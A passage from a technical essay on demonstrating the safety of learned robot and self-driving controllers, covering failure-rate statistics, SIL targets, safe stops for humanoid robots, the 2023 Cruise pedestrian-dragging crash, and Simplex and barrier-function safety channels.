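| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The differences are far too large to be chance. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have been in about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its cars would normally have 8 such crashes over this distance, that would still be 86 per cent fewer than human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

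The comparison method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

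At an assumed average speed of 25 mph, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time give a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence. This observed rate is of the same order of magnitude as SIL 2, but it isn't a rate of dangerous failures, because other drivers caused some of the crashes and a car can fail dangerously without hurting anyone.

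Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't publish one.

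The figures also cover only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. Its cities get hardly any snow, so the record can't show how the cars would handle it. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, and the record might look less impressive against sober, attentive drivers. The miles come from many software releases, but the bound applies to one unchanged system.

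A result for a single city can be misleading too. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its website shows as a 100 per cent reduction. But the upper bound on the serious crash rate is then 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles. This is higher than the local human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record does not show an improvement by itself. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash give a bound of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15, which is enough by itself to show an improvement.

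### From task success to failures per hour

Robot developers usually report the percentage of tasks that a policy completes, not its failures per hour. Converting between the two requires only the length of a task. If a robot attempts one task a minute, its average number of failed tasks per hour is 60 times its probability of failing a task.

| Share of tasks completed | Failed tasks per hour |
|---|---|
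| 89% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 |
| 99.99998% | 10⁻⁵, the limit for SIL 1 |
| 99.999998% | 10⁻⁶, the limit for SIL 2 |
| 99.9999998% | 10⁻⁷, the limit for SIL 3 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the highest success rate for a safe task was 89 per cent. If every failed task were dangerous, even a policy that completed 99.9 per cent of its tasks would have a failure rate 60,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

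Most failed tasks are harmless, however. A robot that misses its grip on a plastic part can try again, but a completed task can be dangerous, as Chen and colleagues' tests showed. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. A conventional emergency stop can meet SIL 3 even on a robot whose learned policy often makes it drop things.

If people's safety depends on the policy, developers might try to combine two easier measurements: how often the policy fails, and what share of its failures is dangerous. At 0.06 failures per hour, SIL 2 would require that fewer than one in 60,000 failures be dangerous. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to examine 180,000 failures and find none dangerous. Collecting that many failures would take 3 million hours, as long as the direct test.

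Published robot tests are much shorter than this. Zhu and colleagues tested models with an added safety check. In those tests, a model caused no harm in 13 runs on a real arm, which is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21 per cent. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. These rates apply to deliberately dangerous tasks, not to everyday use.

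### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most hours of driving are uneventful, so testers can save time by simulating mainly the dangerous moments and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 hours, and the learned controller crashes in one of every 1,000 such situations. The crash rate is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

On the road, testers would need about a billion hours to see 100 of these crashes. In a simulator, they can run the dangerous cut-in 100,000 times, count about 100 crashes, and divide the crash rate per run by 10,000 to account for how rare the cut-in is. This estimates the real rate to within about 20 per cent. The general method is importance sampling, in which testers draw situations from an altered distribution q that makes dangerous ones common, then weight each crash by p/q, where p is the situation's probability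 in real traffic.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues used machine learning to choose when the surrounding cars should behave dangerously. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Butler and Finelli's objection to faster testing doesn't apply here, because they considered running the same inputs more quickly, whereas this method, a form of importance sampling, changes which inputs the testers run.

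The estimate depends on a realistic simulator and on knowing how often dangerous cut-ins happen. If the controller crashes in one of 100 real cut-ins but only one of 1,000 simulated ones, perhaps because the simulated images are cleaner, the estimate is ten times too low. It is also ten times too low if dangerous cut-ins are ten times more common than the testers assumed. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require detailed data or validated models.

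Testers can check the simulator by staging cut-ins on a test track, but confirming a crash probability of one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials. They can't stage or simulate a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the estimate leaves it out. Importance sampling therefore works well for known hazards but offers little protection against the heavy tail.

### Starting from prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows for an assessor who has good reasons to trust a system before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to use those reasons. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that few assessors can justify that much detail and that, when failures are rare, the unjustified detail can determine the result.

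Their method asks for less. The assessor states only the probability θ that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. The mathematics then finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. For a failure-free test, the worst case is that a good system only just meets the goal ε, while a bad one only just misses the required limit L. After n hours without a failure, the odds in favour of the good system are

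θ/(1 − θ) × e^((L − ε)n).

For 95 per cent confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁹, the necessary test looks like this:

| Confidence before the test that the system meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 80% | 16 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs 7.5 million test hours, a quarter of the classical 30 million, but that is still about 860 years for one robot. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no test at all, so the result depends heavily on the prior confidence.

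This confidence is hard to justify for a learned controller. By the formula for development methods, 90 per cent confidence would require eight comparable systems that had all met the goal of 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that for even one would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, so the prior confidence would come mostly from it rather than from the network.

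### Deriving a SOTIF validation target

A validation target under ISO 21448 can require far fewer test hours than the zero-failure bound for harm, because it concerns hazardous behaviour, most of which doesn't hurt anyone.

Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the developers accept at most one serious injury from this per 10 million hours. An injury requires three further things: another car has to be close behind, its driver has to fail to stop in time, and the collision has to be severe. If each has a probability of one in ten, then one needless braking in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The car may therefore brake needlessly up to once in 10,000 hours, and the validation target is

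3 × 10,000 = 30,000 hours without needless hard braking.

A hundred test cars can drive this in 300 hours each, whereas a direct test for injuries would take 30 million hours.

The three probabilities make the test 1,000 times shorter, so the claim depends on their accuracy. If each were one in five instead of one in ten, injuries would be eight times as frequent, and the target would rise to 240,000 hours. The probabilities may also be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages could underestimate the risk. In dense, fast traffic, for example, cars follow more closely, drivers have less time to react and collisions can be more severe.

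The method also helps least with the most serious failures. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian directly in front of it, there may be no driver to intervene and little time for the pedestrian to escape. The probabilities are then close to one, so the validation target is almost as long as the test for injuries. The method is still useful for errors that other people can usually correct, as long as testers record every such error, including those with no consequences.

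### Evidence that arrives after release

Large fleets now collect more operating hours than machine safety engineers could expect from a test. A fleet of 10,000 identical robots, each working 16 hours a day, would run for 160,000 hours a day and reach the 30 million hours needed for SIL 3 in about six months. The manufacturer could then demonstrate a failure rate that was impossible to demonstrate before release.

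In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some products containing complex software had proved extremely reliable, such as US telephone switches that were out of service for no more than three minutes a year. But they argued that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time. Similarly, Waymo's record now supports conclusions about serious injuries that no test programme could have supported before the service began.

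Robots' operating hours, however, have to meet the same four premises. Ten thousand robots in similar warehouses provide less varied experience than their total hours suggest, and they can all fail together if a new type of packaging causes errors in the network they share. The manufacturer also needs to hear about every dangerous failure. Waymo's figures benefit from a US rule that requires operators to report crashes, even minor ones, but a robot's manufacturer may never hear about a near miss in a factory.

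Updates are the greatest difficulty because testing done before an update may no longer count. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take almost four weeks without a serious crash to show that a single software release is no worse than human drivers on serious injuries. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months. Developers who update more often than that have to argue that the new release is similar enough to the old one, or at least no worse.

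People also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. A large fleet running 160,000 hours a day would reveal a bad controller quickly. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would produce a dangerous failure on most days, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ about one a week. But each failure could injure someone who never agreed to be part of a test. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to limit this risk by releasing vehicles in stages. A small fleet runs first, and its safe hours justify a slightly larger one for a limited period. This seems the most defensible way to use fleet evidence, provided that something other than the learned controller's unproven failure rate keeps people safe in the first stage.

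## A safe state that does not depend on the controller

Most machines protect people from a failing controller by stopping. A safe state is a condition in which the machine's risk is acceptable, usually standstill with the power off. If a separate device can always bring the machine to that state, engineers can certify the stop without knowing how often the controller makes mistakes. This works for a robot arm bolted to the floor and only partly for a car in traffic, but it doesn't work for a robot that has to balance.

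### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of robot arms:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and hold it still | On |

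A Category 0 stop does not depend on the controller. It cuts power to the robot arm, and the brakes in the arm's joints close. The arm may leave its planned path, according to the glossary for Universal Robots' UR30, but it stops moving.

A Category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm, then cuts the power. ABB's IRC5 robot controller cuts it after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The arm would lose power even if the motors failed to brake.

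A Category 2 stop relies on power and a working controller throughout. The sensor maker wenglor's reference page *Stop Category* therefore rules it out for shutting down when there is danger. Universal Robots uses Category 2 stops, but its arms switch to a Category 0 stop if they exceed a safety limit or if a safety-related part has a fault.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational design

A fail-passive machine becomes harmless when it loses power and stays harmless without energy or computation, so its stopping device has to work only at the moment of the stop. Some conventional machines are not fail-passive. For example, a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, says more generally that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and recommends that engineers approve a way out of each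 action in advance.

A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault because it has no safe state it can reach. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its flight computer has to work until landing, which is why Butler and Finelli's reliability target applied to a whole ten-hour flight. Engineers usually install several channels so that the others can take over when one fails. This is expensive, and it helps only if the channels don't all produce the same error.

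### A humanoid in a certified work cell

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, tried to apply the classical method to a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot. The robot picks up a one-inch cube beside a conveyor, carries it and puts it down, in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side. A stop works like this:

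1. A person steps through the light curtain or presses the emergency-stop button.
2. A safety controller outside the robot registers this and sends a stop command over a wireless link, using a protocol that detects lost, late or corrupted messages.
3. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and passes it to the robot's walking controller.
4. The walking controller brings the robot to a balanced stand and keeps it there until an operator resets the system.

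Engineers can assess the first two steps with established methods, because certified components carry them out. The last two steps replace the contactors of a normal emergency stop, and nobody has a failure rate for them. The robot's computer is ordinary hardware without a safety rating, and the walking controller is Unitree's own. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap and do not claim a certified safety level for the whole robot.

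Contactors to cut the power would be easy to add, but without power the robot falls. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 170 joules, more than 500 times the kinetic energy of a ten-kilogram arm moving at 0.25 m/s.

Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the balanced stop to Category 1. Category 2 seems closer, since the robot needs power to remain standing. But unlike an arm in a Category 2 stop, the robot can't switch to Category 0 when something goes wrong. A robot that sat down and then switched itself off would fit Category 1 better, but it would still need its controller to sit down safely.

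### Why a walking robot cannot simply freeze

If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step. A simple model of walking, which treats the robot as a mass at height h on a weightless leg, shows where the foot has to go. At speed v, the robot can come to rest over its foot if it places the foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

v × √(h/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Researchers call this place the capture point. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground, it is 0.27 metres ahead at 1 m/s and 0.80 metres ahead at 3 m/s. Above a certain speed, the robot can't reach it in one step and needs several, if it can stay upright at all.

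Braking harder doesn't always make a stop safer, because a sudden halt can topple the robot. The shortest safe stop therefore depends on the robot's speed and where it is in its stride. Ding and colleagues conclude that engineers must plan for the slowest case, in which the stop command arrives while the robot is on one leg.

### Stopping time and distance

The study divides the time between a person's entry and the robot's standstill into six parts:

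| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link delivers the command | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

The longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1. Only 0.1 seconds of this comes from equipment that engineers can assess by established methods.

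The total includes the normal delay of the wireless link. The link has a watchdog, a timer that makes the robot stop by itself if no valid message arrives for 192 ms, so a command could take up to 192 ms without the system treating the link as lost. The worst case has to use that figure, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds.

The time determines how far the light curtain must be from the hazard. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such safeguards, gives the minimum distance as

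S = K·T + C.

K is the speed at which a person approaches, set at 1,600 mm/s for walking, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far part of the body can get through the curtain before a beam detects it. It equals 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, in millimetres. For example, with d = 30 mm, C is 128 mm, and the distances are:

| Stopping time | Minimum distance |
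|---|---|
| 1.12 s | 1.92 m |
| 1.27 s | 2.16 m |

Both distances are greater than the width of the cell. The formula also assumes that the hazard stays where it is, but a humanoid may be walking towards the person. At 0.5 m/s, it could travel up to another 0.6 metres before it stops. Ding and colleagues limit this movement by restricting the robot's speed and where it walks.

With enough space, engineers could keep the contactors and let the robot fall. Suppose the curtain and the safety controller take 0.1 seconds to respond, and a robot 1.3 metres tall then takes one second to fall. A person could walk 1.76 metres in those 1.1 seconds, and the robot could fall 1.3 metres towards them. With the 128 mm allowance, the curtain would have to be about 3.2 metres from the robot. This would restore a stop that doesn't depend on the walking controller, but it would take up floor space and damage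 robots. It would not help where people and humanoids work side by side.

### Twelve stops without a fall

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. In three trials each, they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its cable, or stopped the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced stand in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

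They consider these times consistent with their budget. But the watchdog limit plus the stopping time in the slowest trial comes to about 1.2 seconds, so the robot may sometimes need slightly more than a second to stop.

Twelve trials are also too few to show that the robot rarely falls. By the zero-failure bound, twelve trials without a fall are consistent with a fall rate of up to about 22 per cent. Excluding a rate of one fall in 1,000 stops would require about 3,000 stops without a fall, covering every phase of walking and carrying. The study leaves such reliability tests to later work.

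### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

If a balanced stop works only from some positions and speeds, a monitor could warn when the robot is about to leave that range. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 performing a similar carrying task. Three of these researchers also worked on the Siemens study.

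The researchers recorded the robot's states as it worked, loaded each into a simulator and triggered a stop. The stop controller tries to bring the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a default position. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled the state unsafe. They concentrated on states near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the network made the most mistakes.

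On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones. The labels for these recordings also came from simulated stops, so the test doesn't show how often the real robot would have fallen. Most of the unsafe states in the simulation tests involved no fall. The legs stood still, but the arms hit something while moving to the default position because the stop controller doesn't account for the surroundings.

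Nearly a third of the safe states caused a false alarm, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little work done. Missed alarms are more dangerous, and in simulation the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent when the floor had more friction than in training. An alarm also has to come while the robot can still stop. This requires a safety margin, which causes more false alarms.

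Sun and colleagues argue that their most cautious setting satisfies SIL 2 because it caught more than 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation, but this is not convincing. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 function to fail in up to 1 per cent of cases only if it has to act less than once a year. About 30 per cent of the states sampled from this robot's work were unsafe, so the monitor has to act far more often. Even with one unsafe state an hour, missing 0.6 per cent would mean 6 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit for functions in frequent use. A miss leads to harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment, but such moments would have to be very rare for the monitor to meet the limit. The accuracy was also measured only in simulation and provides no evidence about hardware failures or development errors.

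*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains both the stopping behaviour and two networks that estimate whether the stop will succeed. If either estimate is too unfavourable, the robot stops trying to stay upright and lets its joints yield slowly, which partly damps its fall. In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. Success became much less likely as speed rose from 2 to 3 m/s.

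The two networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9 per cent, in conditions like those they were trained in. On the recordings of human movement, they wrongly approved 18.5 per cent of the stops that failed. The researchers also triggered stops on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of several movements. On each of the three easiest movements, one to three of 30 stops failed, and on the hardest, 28 did. The researchers inferred these failures from the networks' outputs, because they hadn't recorded the robot's posture. The predictions are good enough to reduce the number of falls, but a certified stop needs far stronger evidence.

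### A standard for robots that balance

Existing robot standards don't fully cover robots that have to balance while moving around industrial workplaces. In 2025, MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, published a case for a new standard. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

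The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. As of mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes or shops. A second part will cover installing such robots for a particular task.

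### Stopping in traffic

A car stays upright when its motor stops, but it may stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An automated vehicle that can't continue driving must therefore reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates how safe this state is. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but it doesn't require the remaining risk to be minimal.

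Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, planned several ways to reach this condition. After a moderate malfunction, the car would pull over to the side of the road. If the main driving system partly failed, a backup would steer the car away from places such as junctions while it slowed down, which made the design fail-operational for a short time. If the main system failed completely, the car would stop in its lane.

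On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without a driver or passengers was crossing a junction in San Francisco next to a Nissan driven by a person. The engineering firm Exponent later analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. |
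| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane. Braking at this moment would have avoided contact. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's system commanded braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and then ran over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car began to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered another stop. |
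| 8.8 s | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so in SOTIF terms the causes were functional insufficiencies.

The car should have stayed where it was. Cruise's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but a stop in the outermost lane after a side collision. The system used its tracking data to work out the point of impact, and it wrongly placed the woman beside the car because, just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there even under the rule for side collisions, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map caused the system to search for another place to stop.

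Koopman argues that a car should not move after such a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. A short wait might have been enough here. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) also suggests that Cruise may have chosen the immediate pull-over because of public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic.

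The evidence comes mainly from investigations that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the accompanying report, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. But Cruise's recall supports the main finding about the pull-over. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023 because they could try to pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

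A factory machine can be stopped safely without knowing what is around it. A self-driving car must either stop at once or move to a safer place first, and the wrong choice can kill. That choice depends on the car's perception, which a collision makes less reliable. When a Cruise car dragged a woman trapped underneath it, its backup driving system did not help because nothing had broken. A simple comparison of wheel speeds ended the dragging, even though the system never recognised the woman under the car.

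### What comes from legs, traffic and learning

A robot doesn't lose its safe state just because its controller is learned. An arm bolted to the floor still has one when a vision-language-action model controls it. The arm may be holding a hot pan when it stops, but a programmed arm would have the same problem.

A humanoid with a programmed balance controller would also fall without power, and it would have to reach the same capture point, so Ding and colleagues' argument applies to any balancing robot. A programmed controller usually rests on an explicit model of the robot's motion that engineers can use to estimate when a stop will work, although the estimate depends on how well the model describes slipping feet and flexible joints. With a learned controller, engineers have to find the limits mostly by trial, as Sun, Long and their colleagues did.

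Learning probably played a limited part in the San Francisco accident. Cruise used a neural network to predict how other road users would move, and the network did not predict that the woman would end up in the car's lane. Her legs were visible in a side camera while the car dragged her, and Koopman suspects that the training data contained no such images. But people at Cruise chose to let the car move by itself after a side collision, and a hand-programmed car with the same rule would also have moved if it had misjudged the point of impact in the same way.

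Developers can at least keep the stop separate from the task. Long and colleagues train their stop controller once for each type of robot and give it no information about what the robot was doing, so a new task doesn't require a new stop controller. The separation is incomplete because the stop controller sends its commands through the robot's learned walking network, so retraining that network also changes how the robot stops.

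## A separate safety channel around the learned controller

Most robot makers avoid the problems described so far by leaving the learned controller out of the safety function. That controller steers the robot, while a conventional safety channel slows or stops it when someone is in danger. Michael Bearman of Vecna Robotics defends this approach in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. He expects the AI to be wrong sometimes, and a warehouse vehicle can weigh 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg). The part that stops the vehicle should therefore follow fixed rules that engineers can check.

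The PFHD calculation supports this approach. For a safety function that acts often, engineers assume that somebody will need it soon after it fails, so they leave out how often the controller creates a danger. In principle, a network that commands a dangerous movement every minute has the same calculated risk as one that does so once a year. Engineers have to specify behaviour and measure a failure rate only for the safety channel.

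### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture by Sha and colleagues. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A simple backup controller can only keep the machine safe, and engineers verify it thoroughly.
- A switching rule, also verified, determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

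*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The complex controller can be a human pilot, and the backup is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The backup doesn't need to be able to complete a mission, and this one couldn't. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to learned controllers. The network proposes actions, but whether they are carried out depends on the safety channel.

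The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 metre to stop. If the switching rule runs ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over by the time the obstacle is 1.2 metres away.

In the original design, the backup then keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the backup hand control back and retrains the network on the commands that caused the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. While the machine is running, the system checks each new plan for reaching safety, and if a plan fails the check, it follows the last one that passed. The paper includes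 a proof that this prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even when the neural controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command entirely. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Engineers define a number h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. They then permit only commands that satisfy

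dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

For the braking robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the acceleration and b the strongest braking. A suitable h is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

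h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (the robot may hold its speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
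| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter applies the permitted command closest to the network's output. If the network outputs an acceleration command of 1 m/s² at a distance of 2 metres, the filter makes the robot brake at 1 m/s² instead. At 5 metres, it leaves the same command unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can decelerate at b or more. On a wet floor where it can brake at only 1 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2 metres to stop. If it starts braking 1 metre from the obstacle, it will hit it at 1.4 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed.

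### Protective modes on factory floors

Factories already use simpler versions of this idea. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, describes two ways for people and robots to share a space without a fence. Its 2025 edition incorporates the detailed guidance from ISO/TS 15066.

In speed and separation monitoring, a safety-rated sensor measures how close people are. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops before they can reach it. The formula for the minimum distance is like the one for light curtains but adds the robot's own travel, so a slower robot may work closer to people.

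Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. Engineers can calculate a permitted speed by treating the struck body part as a spring of stiffness k. If μ is the combined effective mass of the arm and the body part, the energy of the blow, ½μv², compresses the spring until it pushes back with a force F, which stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives

v = F/√(μk).

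With a permitted force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 8 kilograms, the arm's speed limit is 0.63 m/s. If a vision-language-action model outputs a command of 2 m/s, the safety controller keeps the arm from moving that fast.

Both modes have drawbacks. Epson's *The Secret to Safer Automation*, a vendor's comparison, notes that fenced robots are fast and precise but can't work with people, that sensor-guarded robots take more effort to set up, and that force-limited robots are slow and less precise.

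### Five conditions, three machines

A safety channel makes the network's errors harmless only under five conditions. They are easy to meet for a fenced arm and hard to meet for a car:

| Condition | Fenced arm | Mobile robot among people | Car in city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor senses the hazard | Yes, with a switch on the gate | Mostly, with a laser scanner | Usually only with a neural network |
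| Engineers can write down the safe region | Yes: gate closed or arm stopped | Yes, in distances and speeds | Only by assuming how other people will move |
| The backup works from the edge of that region | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, if the brakes grip as assumed | Not always, since a stopped car can be in danger |
| The channel and the controller share no cause of failure | Yes, with separate wiring | Yes, with a dedicated scanner | Doubtful if they share cameras or training data |
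| Interventions are rare enough for useful work | Yes | Depends on how crowded the site is | Depends on how cautious the rules are |

A humanoid fails the third condition even behind a fence, because it has no safe stop without its walking controller.

The gate switch and the laser scanner work because they don't have to recognise people. The robot stops for any open gate or any object in the scanner's field, whether a person or a pallet. But a scanner measures only distance. Bearman describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. A safety channel that limits only distance and speed could not have detected what was in the can.

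### When the monitor needs a neural network

A car can't brake for every object ahead of it, because parked cars, signs and oncoming traffic are nearly always in view. Restricting the monitor to very close obstacles only partly helps. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, so if its monitor reacted only to obstacles within 10 metres, the car would still hit them at about 26 km/h. To react earlier, the monitor has to predict which objects will be in the car's path, and developers usually use neural networks for that.

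One alternative is a monitor that checks the network's output for inconsistencies. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres had to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times without giving a warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios and needed less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time.

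That is a good result for a simple check, but in both misses the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects already classified as pedestrians, so a consistent mistake doesn't violate it. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. Engineers can apply this rule to recorded data with correct labels, but a car on the road has no such labels, so it would need a second source of information, such as a radar.

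Industrial robots are also starting to use neural networks in their safety channels. NVIDIA describes AI-based cameras, mounted around the workplace, that slow or stop robots when someone enters a protected area. The company says the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected its safety concept for an autonomous forklift. A concept inspection is an early step and does not measure a failure rate. Once the robot's stop depends on such a camera system, the network is part of the safety function, so the problems of specifying and testing a neural network also apply to the safety channel.

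### Safe regions that are hard to write down

Researchers have begun to put barrier functions around vision-language-action models. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses one to keep a robot arm away from an object it should not touch, such as a glass. One neural network names the hazard, another finds it in the camera image, and the software draws an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm outside the ellipsoid.

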